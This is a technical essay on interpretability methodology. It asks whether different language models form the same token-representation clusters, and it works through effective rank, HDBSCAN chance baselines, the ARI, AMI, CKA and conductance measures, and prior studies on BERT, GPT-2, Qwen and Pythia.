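Comparing trained and untrained attention heads works in ALBERT because the model has no causal mask. In untrained ALBERT, every head mixes tokens freely, with Fiedler values around 0.97, while some heads in trained ALBERT keep groups of tokens apart. This is reasonable evidence that one model family learns cluster-like attention.

The companion post still compares trained and untrained GPT-2 on this measure. It reports lower values in the trained models and concludes that training restricts which tokens can attend to each other, but it does not discuss the mask. Any differences that remain after the rescaling may partly reflect where the program stopped, so they add little to the evidence from ALBERT.

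Studies of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need untrained models as controls for a similar reason. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2 can score well on automatic tests of interpretability, even though their features do not recur when the SAEs are retrained from a different random seed.

From about layer 7 of trained GPT-2 Large, unclustered tokens receive almost 90% of the attention, although they make up only about half of the tokens. The companion post suggests that one token in a fixed position may receive much of this attention, in which case little can be inferred from the figure about the other unclustered tokens. Otherwise, unclustered tokens may matter more to later layers than clustered ones.

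### The same effective rank in different models

The number of clusters isn't the only quantity that looks similar across models. The companion post reports an effective rank near 250 in the trained models, although their vectors have very different numbers of dimensions. Effective rank estimates how many directions a set of vectors really uses. The calculation puts the token vectors into a matrix, finds its singular values $s_i$ (the amount of spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions) and computes

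$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

The result is 1 if all the vectors lie along one line, and it can't exceed the number of vectors or the number of dimensions, whichever is smaller.

*Part 1* gives much lower effective ranks: about 1.6 for GPT-2 small, 5 to 55 for GPT-2 Large and 1.4 for ALBERT-base after an extended run. These come from raw vectors, so vector length affects them. For example, 400 perpendicular vectors of equal length have an effective rank of 400, but if one becomes 1,000 times as long, the effective rank falls to about 10. The project's code also computes effective rank with every vector scaled to length one. The companion post probably plots that version, although it doesn't specify.

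An effective rank of 250 doesn't mean that the tokens are well spread out, either. If every pair among 450 unit vectors has a cosine similarity of 0.95, their effective rank is still about 250. The vectors share one dominant direction, but their small differences span hundreds of others, and the formula gives those differences considerable weight. The tokens of GPT-2 small could therefore have an effective rank near 250 while all pointing in nearly the same direction.

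The number of tokens is a simpler explanation for part of the agreement between models, which the companion post calls very strange and suggests might come from the embeddings. The models have at least 768 dimensions and the prompts have at most about 512 tokens, so the number of tokens sets the upper limit on effective rank in every model. Adding dimensions makes little difference once there are more dimensions than tokens. Even 450 random vectors would have an effective rank of roughly 400 in 768 dimensions and 440 in 2,048.

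The change in effective rank with depth is more informative. In all four GPT-2 models, effective rank drops as soon as the tokens enter, rises slightly, dips again about a third of the way through, climbs slowly and then falls sharply at the end. In ALBERT, it instead rises steeply, levels off and then declines. The shared GPT-2 pattern is the posts' best evidence that changes occur at similar relative depths in different models, but it holds within one family and concerns the whole cloud of tokens. It doesn't show that clusters form or merge at those depths.

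### What count would random points give?

The companion post says prompt length doesn't affect the count of 50 clusters, but this can't be true in general, since a 23-token prompt can form at most 11 clusters of two or more tokens. If half the tokens in a 450-token prompt fall into 50 clusters, each cluster has 4 or 5 tokens on average. HDBSCAN might find groups this small even in points with no structure, and it would help to know how many.

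Neither post reports that number, but we can estimate it. Random directions in hundreds of dimensions have nearly independent distances from one another. If a group began wherever two points were each other's nearest neighbour, there would be about one group for every four points, or 112 among 450. HDBSCAN is stricter. With a minimum cluster size of 2, the software by default also sets $k$ to 2, so a point can join a group only at a distance that reaches its second-nearest neighbour. Under this rule, the expected number of starting groups is about 0.074 per point:

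| Number of points | Expected starting groups |
|---|---|
| 306 | about 23 |
| 450 | about 33 |
| 512 | about 38 |

This is a rough upper estimate, because HDBSCAN's last step can merge some of the starting groups. Random points in fewer dimensions would give a somewhat different figure, but in wide models the estimate depends on the number of points and hardly at all on the model's width. We should therefore expect a count in the tens, similar in a 768-dimensional model and a 1,600-dimensional one, even without any shared structure.

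The untrained models' counts, about 35 or slightly below, are close to this estimate. The trained models' count of 50 is about one and a half times as high, which suggests that they have some structure that random points lack. That structure could be simple. A 450-token English passage usually contains several dozen distinct tokens that occur more than once, such as commas, "the" and the name of the person it describes. If a model merely kept the copies of each token close together, HDBSCAN could find several dozen clusters. Different models would then have similar counts because they were given the same passage.

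The experimenters partly checked for this by looking at tokens in stable layers that were each other's nearest neighbour. Most of these pairs consisted of two different tokens, which they labelled "semantic", so repeated tokens are unlikely to explain everything. But the label requires only that the tokens differ, so "The" and "the" would qualify, as would two unrelated words that happened to be close. About half of random points in a high-dimensional space also have a mutual nearest neighbour, so the existence of these pairs is not evidence of meaning.

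The next phase of the project, as *Part 1* describes it, concerns the value matrices and the pairs of tokens that move apart when the energy falls. It doesn't include a comparison of cluster membership between models.

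## What would count as evidence that two models share clusters?

To compare cluster membership, a researcher runs the same text through two models, matches up their tokens, picks a layer in each model, clusters the vectors and scores how well the two groupings agree. The choices made at each step can raise or lower the score, regardless of what the models have in common. The score also means little without a baseline, the score the models would get by chance or for some uninteresting reason, and a ceiling, the score two copies of the same model would get.

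### Matching tokens and layers

Models with the same tokenizer split a text identically, so the 57th token in one corresponds to the 57th in the other. With different tokenizers, "1989" might be one token in model A but two, "198" and "9", in model B. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) matches tokens across four models with a program that reads all the token sequences in parallel. When the next token is the same string in every model, the program records a match. Otherwise it keeps adding the next token to whichever model's string is shortest until all the strings agree, so "1989" is matched to "198" and "9" together. The program ignores differences in capitalisation, spacing and Unicode form, and abandons the rest of a passage if any model's string runs past 16 tokens.

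Ognev and colleagues keep only the last token's vector from each match, because under a causal mask the vectors of earlier tokens contain no information about later ones. BERT has no causal mask, so its last token doesn't have this advantage.

On English web pages, 93% of the matches involved a single token from each model. The program fully aligned all but 9 of 11,505 passages. Seven of the failures came from Khmer, Hebrew or Lao text, and two from long identification numbers. Matches with several tokens could still distort the clusters, because the vector for a "9" that is part of a year might lie near other nines and not near other years. Researchers can check for this by recomputing the score on single-token matches only.

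Choosing layers is harder because nobody knows in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another. The simplest rule is to compare layers at the same relative depth. In one experiment, Ognev and colleagues use layer 14 of Qwen3 and layer 8 of Llama-3.2, both roughly halfway through. The researcher should choose the depths before seeing any scores.

Reporting the best score among all pairs of layers from two models overstates their similarity, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) explains. GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL have 12 and 48 layers, which makes 576 pairs. Even if the models had nothing in common, some pairs would score well by chance, and the highest of the 576 scores would usually be well above the average. Deeper models have more pairs, so they can look more alike simply because more pairs were compared. The paper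 shows that the excess is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$ for $M$ pairs, so going from 144 pairs to 576 raises the limit by only 13%. Most of the inflation therefore comes from taking the maximum rather than from the extra pairs in deeper models.

Comparing layers at a fixed depth can miss shared clusters, because two models might form the same clusters at different depths. Searching for the best-matching layers is valid if the researcher repeats the whole search on shuffled data and compares the best real score with the best shuffled scores, as Gröger and colleagues recommend. The researcher can also choose the layers on half of the texts and compute the score on the other half.

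### Clustering and the tokens left out

The comparison should use the same clustering method and settings for both models, and subtract the vectors' common offset in both or in neither. It also helps to cluster only the matched tokens, so that HDBSCAN has the same number of points in each model.

The tokens that HDBSCAN leaves unclustered are a bigger problem. Suppose each model leaves out 200 tokens of a 400-token prompt and groups the rest into 50 clusters of four. If the researcher treats the unclustered tokens as one more cluster, that cluster contains 19,900 pairs of tokens, while the 50 real clusters contain 300 in total. Any score that counts pairs would then mostly measure whether the models leave out the same tokens.

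It is better to report two results. One is how many tokens both models leave out, compared with the 100 expected by chance in this example. The other is how well the groupings agree on the tokens that both models cluster. Each prompt may have only about 100 such tokens, so the comparison needs many prompts. Tokens in the same prompt affect one another, so error bars should come from resampling whole prompts, not individual tokens.

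### A twelve-token example

Suppose a text has 12 tokens, and two models group them like this:

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 9, 10, 11, 12 |
| Model B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 9, 10 | 7, 8, 11, 12 |

Both models have three clusters of four tokens. The 12 tokens make 66 pairs, of which 10 are together in both models and 40 are apart in both. The Rand index is the share of pairs grouped the same way in both models, which is 50/66, or 0.76. Much of this agreement would occur by chance, because most pairs are apart in any grouping with several clusters. If we shuffled model B's labels among the tokens, the Rand index would still average 0.60.

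The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of tokens in both cluster $i$ of model A and cluster $j$ of model B, and let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the sizes of those clusters. Then

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2}-E}{\frac12\left[\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}+\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}\right]-E},\qquad E=\frac{\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

Here $\binom{m}{2}$ is the number of pairs among $m$ tokens, and $E$ is the number of pairs we would expect to share a cluster in both models by chance. In the example, 18 pairs share a cluster in each model, 10 pairs do so in both, and $E$ is about 4.9. The ARI is therefore $(10-4.9)/(18-4.9)$, or 0.39.

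Suppose tokens 1–4 are four copies of the word "the". The ARI of the remaining eight tokens is −0.17, which is worse than chance, so all of the agreement came from both models grouping the copies of "the" together.

The ARI also doesn't distinguish between different kinds of disagreement. If model B had instead split each of model A's clusters into two clusters of two tokens, the ARI would be 0.42, almost the same as before, even though model B's clusters would be finer than model A's and wouldn't conflict with them. We can tell these cases apart by measuring what share of the token pairs grouped together in model B are also grouped together in model A. This share is 100% for the split and 56% in the original example.

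### Other ways to compare groupings

Since the ARI counts pairs, large clusters dominate it. A cluster of 40 tokens contributes 780 pairs, and a cluster of four contributes six. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) is less lopsided. It starts from the mutual information, which measures how much a token's cluster in one model tells us about its cluster in the other:

$$\mathrm{MI}=\sum_{ij}\frac{n_{ij}}{n}\log\frac{n\,n_{ij}}{a_i b_j},\qquad \mathrm{AMI}=\frac{\mathrm{MI}-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MI}]}{\frac12(H_A+H_B)-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MI}]}$$

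$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MI}]$ is the average mutual information when the labels are shuffled, and $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the entropies of the two groupings, which are larger when there are many clusters of similar size. Like the ARI, the AMI is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree only as much as chance would predict. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) uses the AMI to compare clusters of word representations with human categories such as "bird".

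In the 12-token example, the AMI is 0.47 with all the tokens and −0.13 without the copies of "the". For the other eight tokens, the mutual information between the two clusterings is exactly 0, so knowing a token's cluster in model A doesn't help us predict its cluster in model B.

To find out which particular clusters correspond, a researcher can use the score with which the LessWrong project tracked clusters from layer to layer. It is called the Jaccard overlap, and for clusters $S$ and $T$ it is

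$$J(S,T)=\frac{|S\cap T|}{|S\cup T|}$$

The researcher again picks the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total overlap, then averages the overlaps, counting any cluster without a partner as 0. Bolik and colleagues apply the same formula to sets of active SAE features, so it is convenient for comparing clusters with SAE features.

The weakness of matched overlap is that choosing the best pairing of clusters guarantees some overlap. The matched overlap of 0.33 for tokens 5–12 does not indicate partial agreement, because shuffled labels would average 0.47 and 0.33 is the lowest score possible for two groupings into clusters of these sizes.

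### Measures that use neighbours and distances

HDBSCAN might miss a group in model B that is nearly as dense as the ones it reports. Conductance avoids this by clustering only one of the models. The researcher builds a neighbour graph from model B's vectors by linking each token to its nearest neighbours, then takes a cluster $S$ from model A and computes

$$\mathrm{Cond}(S)=\frac{\text{links from tokens in }S\text{ to tokens outside }S}{\text{all links from tokens in }S}$$

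One test is to take a cluster of tokens from model A and measure its conductance in a graph built from model B. Low conductance means that tokens grouped together in A are also close together in B. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) takes clusters from the smallest Pythia model and measures their conductance in graphs built from larger Pythia models, where random sets of tokens score close to 1. The paper's vectors record how strongly each part of a model responds when a token in its context gets more weight in the data, and are not token representations.

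Their graph links each point to 45 neighbours, which would be too many for in-text clusters. A token in a cluster of five can have at most four links inside it, so with 45 unweighted links per token, even a perfect cluster would have a conductance of at least 0.91. Four neighbours would make more sense for clusters this small.

Low conductance also doesn't mean that model B has the same cluster. If model A puts all punctuation into one cluster and model B has separate clusters for commas and full stops, the punctuation cluster could have a conductance of 0 in model B's graph. Testing model B's clusters in model A's graph would reveal the difference, because many links in that graph would run between commas and full stops.

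The mutual nearest-neighbour score needs no clustering at all. If $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ tokens closest to token $i$ in model A, then

$$\mathrm{mKNN}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Gröger and colleagues prove that unrelated representations score $k/(n-1)$ on average, whatever the vectors' dimension. For $n = 400$ tokens and $k = 10$ neighbours, this is about 0.025. But a high score isn't evidence of clusters. If the tokens were evenly spaced along a line, in the same order in both models, every token would have the same neighbours in both, even though neither model had clusters.

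### How CKA can hide a change of partners

CKA compares all the pairwise similarities at once. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' vectors, one row per token, after subtracting each model's average vector. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\|X^{\top}Y\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

CKA can be high even when two models cluster most tokens differently. Suppose both models place the 12 tokens in a plane, with tokens 1–4 ("the") at (4, 0) and the other two clusters at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Then "the" is about six units from everything else, while the other two clusters are only two units apart. The CKA is 9216/9280, or 0.99, even though each of tokens 5–12 keeps only one of its three cluster partners from one model to the other. This is because the models agree on the long distance, which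 contributes far more to CKA than the short one. Without tokens 1–4, the CKA falls to 0.

In a real model, a few tokens with very long vectors could have the same effect as the copies of "the" do here. So the LessWrong project's CKA scores near 1 between neighbouring layers don't establish that tokens stayed in the same clusters.

CKA also has a chance level, which Gröger and colleagues show grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of tokens. For 400 tokens with random, unrelated vectors, it is about 0.66 when both models have 768 dimensions and 0.80 when both have 1,600. Real token vectors are less evenly spread than random ones, which lowers these figures, but wider models can still score higher without being more similar.

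Here are all the measures for the example, each with its average score under shuffled labels. Conductance, where lower is better, is averaged over model A's clusters in model B's graph. Conductance and the nearest-neighbour score both use three neighbours per token.

| Measure | All 12 tokens | Shuffled | Tokens 5–12 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rand index | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| ARI | 0.39 | 0 | −0.17 | 0 |
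| AMI | 0.47 | 0 | −0.13 | 0 |
| Matched Jaccard overlap | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Conductance | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| CKA | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.14 |

The choice of baseline matters more here than the choice of measure, because every measure shows agreement on the full set and none does once the copies of "the" are removed.

### Baselines

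Shuffling model B's labels keeps the number and sizes of its clusters and destroys everything else. To judge whether a score $s$ is better than chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffle $K$ times and compute

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{shuffled scores}\ge s\}}{K+1}$$

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible $p$-value is 0.01. A calibrated score is 0 for any score within the usual range of the shuffled scores and 1 for a perfect match.

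The shuffle baseline is too easy to beat. In the 12-token example, only about 1.8% of shuffles reach an ARI of 0.39, so the result is significant at the usual 5% level even though the agreement comes entirely from copies of one word. Shuffling only rules out chance, and models can agree for several reasons other than chance or learned clusters.

The most obvious reason two models' clusters might match is that both group copies of the same word. To check for this, a researcher can keep one copy of each word and recompute the score, as in the example, or count only pairs of different words. "The" and "the" should count as the same word. With a large corpus, a more informative test is to shuffle model B's labels only among copies of the same word. If the real score is higher than the shuffled scores, both models must separate uses of the same word in similar ways. This test works less well on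 a single prompt, because many words occur only once and so keep their labels.

Gordon and colleagues looked for both kinds of evidence within the smallest Pythia model. The model separates the asterisk that means multiplication from the asterisk that marks emphasis, and it groups "will", "must" and "should" together. Word identity can't explain either pattern. Finding the same separations and mixed groups in a second model would be much better evidence of shared clusters than a high overall ARI.

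Clusters may also agree because of token position. Neighbouring tokens may have similar vectors, and the first token is unusual in any model with a causal mask. One control slides all of model B's labels along the text by a random number of places, which keeps runs of neighbouring tokens together but breaks the link to particular words. Another shuffles labels only within short stretches of perhaps 20 tokens, which keeps broad differences between the start and end of the text.

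Many models' embeddings also have a direction that tracks how common each token is, so two models could both separate rare tokens from common ones and agree on little else. Shuffling labels only among tokens of similar frequency tests for this. Ognev and colleagues similarly shuffle SAE features only among those the model uses about equally often, and they report agreement separately for tokens of different frequencies, content types and positions.

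Finally, the researcher should run the whole procedure on untrained copies of both models, with several sets of random weights, because training can explain only the agreement that exceeds the agreement between the untrained copies.

These causes overlap. For example, common words have more copies, so removing copies also removes part of the effect of frequency. A model pair should therefore beat a baseline that controls for several causes at once, such as a shuffle among different words of similar frequency in the same part of the text.

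### Ceilings

An ARI of 0.5 between two models could be disappointing or nearly as good as possible, depending on how reliable the clusters are within one model. Two models could hardly be expected to agree better than two k-means runs on the same model. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, ran k-means five times on GPT-2's vocabulary embeddings for several numbers of clusters between 20 and 1,000, changing only the random starting points. The ARI between runs stayed far above 0 but fell as the number of clusters rose.

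Rerunning HDBSCAN on the same vectors would always give a ceiling of 1, so a fairer test is to leave out a random tenth of the tokens each time and compare how the remaining tokens cluster. For corpus clusters, the researcher can draw two separate samples of documents, cluster each one, and assign a third set of tokens to the clusters from each sample.

The more important ceiling comes from training the same model again from a different random seed, which changes its initial weights and usually the order of its training data. Such models are already publicly available in MultiBERTs for BERT and in PolyPythias for the smaller Pythia models. Within each collection, the architecture, tokenizer and training text are the same, so any disagreement that isn't due to unreliable clustering comes from the seed.

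Variation from retraining an SAE is easy to confuse with variation from retraining the model itself. Ognev and colleagues trained two SAEs from different seeds on one Qwen3 model and found that the activations of their best-matching features had a median correlation of 0.77. This limits how well features could match between different models, but it doesn't measure how much would change if someone trained Qwen3 again, because both SAEs used the same trained model.

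A score is easier to interpret with a baseline and a ceiling. If two models have an ARI of 0.3, the strictest baseline is 0.1, and retrained copies of one model reach 0.5, then the two models' score is halfway between the baseline and the ceiling.

### What different results would mean

The four claims about sharing need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
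| Same number of clusters | On texts of equal length, the counts rise and fall together across models and differ from those of random points | The counts depend only on text length or on HDBSCAN's settings |
| Same timing | Clusters merge at the same relative depths in unrelated trained models, but not in untrained ones | Merging depths differ much more between models than between seeds of one model |
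| Same membership | Scores beat every baseline and come close to those of retrained copies | Scores stay at the baseline, although retrained copies agree well |
| Same function | Moving a token between matching clusters changes both models' predictions in similar ways | Matching moves have no more similar effects than mismatched ones |

Comparisons of cluster membership are likely to give in-between results. If two models' clusters agree more than shuffled labels would, but not after the researcher removes repeated words, the result supports only a narrower claim, such as that both models put copies of a word in the same cluster. If the clusters agree only in early layers, shared embeddings might be enough to explain it. Agreement among the four GPT-2 models would support sharing within that family but would be little evidence about BERT.

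If a model's clusters change whenever the researcher drops a few tokens, they are too unreliable to compare, and the test is inconclusive. If the clusters are stable within each model but differ between copies retrained with different random seeds, that is strong evidence against universality, because the clusters depend on the seed even when everything else is the same.

### Moving a token between clusters

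Researchers can test whether matched clusters have the same function by moving a token's vector from one cluster to another in each model. Suppose membership scores have matched model A's clusters of place names and people's names with two clusters in model B. In model A, the researcher takes the vector of a place name, subtracts the centre of the place cluster and adds the centre of the people cluster. The researcher then runs the later layers as usual and records how the next-token probabilities change. The same move in model B should have a similar effect if the clusters have the same function. For example, if "was born" becomes more likely in model A, it should become more likely in model B too. When the tokenizers differ, the comparison has to use continuations that both models can produce.

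Moving any vector far enough will probably change the output, so the experiment needs controls. One control is to move the vector the same distance in a random direction. Another is to move model B's vector towards a cluster that doesn't match the one in model A. If the two models' predictions change just as similarly in that case, the match between clusters doesn't explain the similarity. In-text clusters are small, which makes their centres imprecise, so the researcher would need to repeat the test on many prompts.

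A researcher can test whether the grouping matters beyond the direction by moving a token's vector along that direction in small steps. If the output changes steadily, the direction is enough to explain the effect. If the output barely changes until the vector nears the edge of its cluster and then changes quickly, the grouping itself probably matters. The researcher can also replace a token's vector with another from the same cluster, or with an equally distant one from outside it. If the grouping matters, the replacement from the same cluster should disrupt the output less.

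A broader test would replace every token's vector at once. Ognev and colleagues do this with SAE reconstructions and measure how much of the model's ability to predict text survives:

$$\frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{average}}-\mathrm{CE}_{\text{replaced}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{average}}-\mathrm{CE}_{\text{original}}}$$

CE is the cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error. $\mathrm{CE}_{\text{average}}$ is the error when every vector is replaced with the overall average. The score is 1 if the replacement being tested doesn't change the error, and 0 if it does no better than replacing every vector with the average.

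A researcher could adapt this test to clusters by grouping tokens according to model B's clusters, then replacing each token's vector in model A with its group's average. For comparison, they would repeat the test with model A's own groups, random groups of the same sizes, and groups that each contain copies of a single word. If model B's groups preserved model A's predictions almost as well as model A's own groups did, and clearly better than the other two kinds, then model A's predictions would depend on the distinctions that model B's clusters capture, whether or not there are empty gaps between the clusters.

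## Do different models put the same tokens in the same clusters?

Models in the same family seem to put many of the same tokens together, while models from different families agree much less. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) reports this result and appears to be the only direct comparison of token-representation clusters across families. It compares corpus clusters, which are built from thousands of separate sentences. No published study seems to have compared the in-text clusters of two models, so the LessWrong question is still open in its original form.

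### Comparing Qwen, Llama and GPT-2

Specht and colleagues collected residual-stream vectors for 100,000 token positions in 5,000 English sentences, at every layer of nine models. The models were GPT-2, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Alibaba's Qwen3 in three sizes, and four training stages of Tulu-3, a model built on Llama-3.1-8B. They scaled each vector to length one and reduced it to 50 dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. They then clustered the vectors using HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 50. HDBSCAN assigned about 65% of the tokens to clusters in early layers and about 40% in later ones, with a median of 45%.

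Each token has a strength of membership, between 0 and 1, in every cluster. If $P_{ic}$ is the membership of token $i$ in cluster $c$, the similarity of two tokens within one model is

$$s(i,j)=1-\frac12\sum_c|P_{ic}-P_{jc}|$$

The agreement between models A and B is then 1 minus the average of $|s_A(i,j)-s_B(i,j)|$ over all pairs of tokens. This is a graded version of the Rand index and, like it, does not correct for chance.

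A simplified case shows how much this could matter. Suppose every token belongs fully to one cluster or to none. By the formula, two tokens have a similarity of 1 if they share a cluster and 0 if they are in different clusters. But two unclustered tokens also have a similarity of 1, as if they shared a cluster. If two models each left out a random 55% of tokens and sorted the rest into many small clusters unrelated to the other model's, they would still score about 0.63. If both left out the same 55% and sorted the rest into 100 equal clusters, again unrelated to the other model's, they would score 0.996.

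These figures are only rough, because real memberships are graded. Still, the high scores among Qwen models could partly reflect agreement on which tokens belong to no cluster. The weak agreement between families is harder to attribute to chance, because chance raises the score. But it could also come from the different tokenizers of Qwen and Llama, or from UMAP, whose results can vary with the random seed (the experiments use only one).

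The comparison also needs an upper reference point, such as the score between two copies of one model trained from different seeds. The study's closest equivalent is Tulu-3, whose training stages all descend from the same pretrained weights. Agreement was highest between neighbouring stages, and the clusters changed most when the model first learned from example answers. So the score rises when models are closely related, but these stages are much easier to match than two separately trained copies would be.

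Specht and colleagues also compared the layers within each model and found that clusters change in a similar sequence across the larger models. The clusters change gradually at first, stay similar through a block of middle layers, change gradually again and then settle in a final block. GPT-2 doesn't follow this sequence. The researchers describe the resemblance as qualitative, so it is weaker evidence than a score for matching depths would be.

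They also asked a language model to label the clusters in Llama and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. In Llama, about 46% of the clusters concerned meaning and 45% grammar, compared with 40% and 53% in Qwen. These shares don't show whether the two models' clusters hold the same tokens. Much of the earlier work on clusters has the same limitation.

### Clusters scored against human categories

Researchers were clustering representations well before 2026, mostly to find out whether the clusters match categories that people already use. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) grouped BERT's vectors for about 210,000 word occurrences from news articles into 1,000 clusters per layer. Their method starts with each occurrence in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters.

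Three annotators looked at 279 clusters from the last layer and judged 87% of them meaningful. Some were fine-grained. BERT, for example, had separate clusters for decimal numbers that stood for percentages and those that stood for sums of money. Only 30% of the last layer's clusters matched a part of speech, meaning that at least 90% of their tokens had the same tag. With nine broad tags instead of the full set, the share rose to 50%.

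*Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to seven 12-layer models, including BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. It used a longer list of categories, from suffixes to word meanings, and again required a 90% match. The share of clusters that matched some category ranged from 43.6% in XLNet to 72.4% in XLM-R. Most of the rest seemed to combine several categories, such as countries with their adjectives.

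In most of the models, clusters based on pieces of spelling were common in early layers, and clusters based on grammar were more common later. ALBERT changed much less with depth, probably because it applies the same layer repeatedly. The two multilingual models had the most matches, many of them for clusters of words with the same letter sequences. Sajjad and colleagues attribute these to the models' tokenizers, which cut words into smaller pieces. So two models' clusters can differ just because their tokenizers split words differently.

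Since all seven models processed the same words, the researchers could also have compared the models' clusters with one another. Instead they scored each model against human categories, and two models can do equally well on that test with entirely different clusters. Consider eight animals:

| | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Human categories | swan, duck, ostrich, sparrow / whale, otter, elephant, mouse |
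| Model A | swan, ostrich / duck, sparrow / whale, elephant / otter, mouse |
| Model B | swan, duck / ostrich, sparrow / whale, otter / elephant, mouse |

Model A separates large animals from small ones, and model B separates water animals from land animals. Every cluster in both models contains only birds or only mammals, so both models have a 100% match with the human categories. Both also have an ARI of 0.36 with those categories. But no two animals share a cluster in both models, and the ARI between the models is −0.17.

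The problem is worse when the human categories are broad. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024), a follow-up to this work, reports that in 95% of RoBERTa's last-layer sentence clusters and 94% of XLM-R's, almost all the sentences had the same sentiment, positive or negative. With only two categories, each model could divide the positive sentences in many different ways without affecting its score. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) applies the approach to models of computer code, examining 350 clusters in CodeBERT's last layer and how they change with further training.

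In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, the widest survey of this kind, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 models, from 300 million to 72 billion parameters. They used 1,049 items, such as "robin" and "chair", that psychologists had sorted into 34 categories in experiments in the 1970s. They ran k-means on each model's vectors for these items, with as many clusters as human categories. The average AMI with the human categories was about 0.45 for the embeddings and 0.55 at each model's best layer. Picking the best layer after seeing the scores inflates the second figure somewhat. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

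We can work out how much agreement between models these scores guarantee. Suppose two models' clusters have the same sizes as the human categories, and each model has an AMI of $a$ with those categories. The AMI between the two models must then be at least

$$2a-1$$

This follows from the triangle inequality, by which two points that are each close to a third can't be very far from each other. But the guarantee is weak for moderate scores. If both models have an AMI of 0.55 with the human categories, their AMI with each other must be at least 0.10, and if both have 0.60, it must be at least 0.20. Their actual agreement could be much higher, and measuring it would require comparing the models directly.

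The same bound holds for the ARI if all three groupings put the same number of pairs together. *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) reports an ARI of 0.82 between Llama 3 8B's clusters and the subjects of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Under that condition, the clusters of a second model with the same score would have an ARI of at least 0.64 with Llama 3 8B's. This would be substantial agreement, but on how to group whole exam questions rather than individual tokens. Each prompt also began with five worked examples, and these usually come from the same subject as the question, which makes grouping by subject easier.

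Models that agree with people on which items belong to a category may still disagree on which items are typical of it. Shani and colleagues compared each item's similarity to its category name in the models with human ratings of how typical the item is. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models. Bolik and colleagues repeated the tests on a small Gemma model, measuring similarity by the overlap between the words' active SAE features. The best match with human categories was slightly lower than with ordinary vectors, and the match with typicality ratings was no better.

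*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) compares models with one another using the similarities between each model's concept representations. The better models resembled each other more, while the weak ones diverged in different ways. So models that score low against a common standard don't necessarily make the same mistakes.

Regularities in the text may be enough to produce the shared categories. Shani and colleagues found that Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word a single vector based on the words that tend to occur near it, scored about as well as recent language models at their best layers. Neither method has attention layers, so attention can't be necessary for such groups to form.

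### Following one model's clusters into larger models

Gordon and colleagues have a theory of how regularities in text produce clusters, and they tested whether one model's clusters persist in others. Their clusters group next-token predictions rather than token representations. A vector describes each prediction, such as "September" after "On", by how sensitive each part of the model is to it.

To get these vectors, the researchers take a trained model and let its weights drift through many small, noisy training steps that keep them near their original values. As the weights change, the errors on different predictions rise and fall. For a part $C$ of the model, such as an attention head, the susceptibility for token $y$ after text $x$ is

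$$\chi^{C}_{xy}=-\operatorname{Cov}\left[\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy}-L\right]$$

Here $\ell_{xy}$ is the error on this prediction, $L$ is the average error over all predictions, and $\phi_C$ is the rise in average error when only the weights in $C$ change. Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. If changes to $C$ that harm the model in general harm this prediction even more, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative. The susceptibility also estimates how $C$ would respond if this combination of text and next token had slightly more weight in the data.

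Pythia-14M, the smallest Pythia model, has 32 parts in this analysis, so each prediction gets a vector of 32 numbers. Gordon and colleagues calculated these vectors for 780,000 predictions, 60,000 from each of 13 sources in the Pile, the Pythia models' training data. They linked neighbouring vectors in a graph and searched outwards from random starting points for groups with low conductance. They discarded groups of fewer than 20 predictions and searches that only took in part of the dense central mass.

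The search found 510 clusters, which average 976 members and together contain about 64% of the predictions. One has 7,071 members, mostly prepositions, and another has 312, mostly months and seasons. About half of the clusters match an SAE feature in Pythia-70M.

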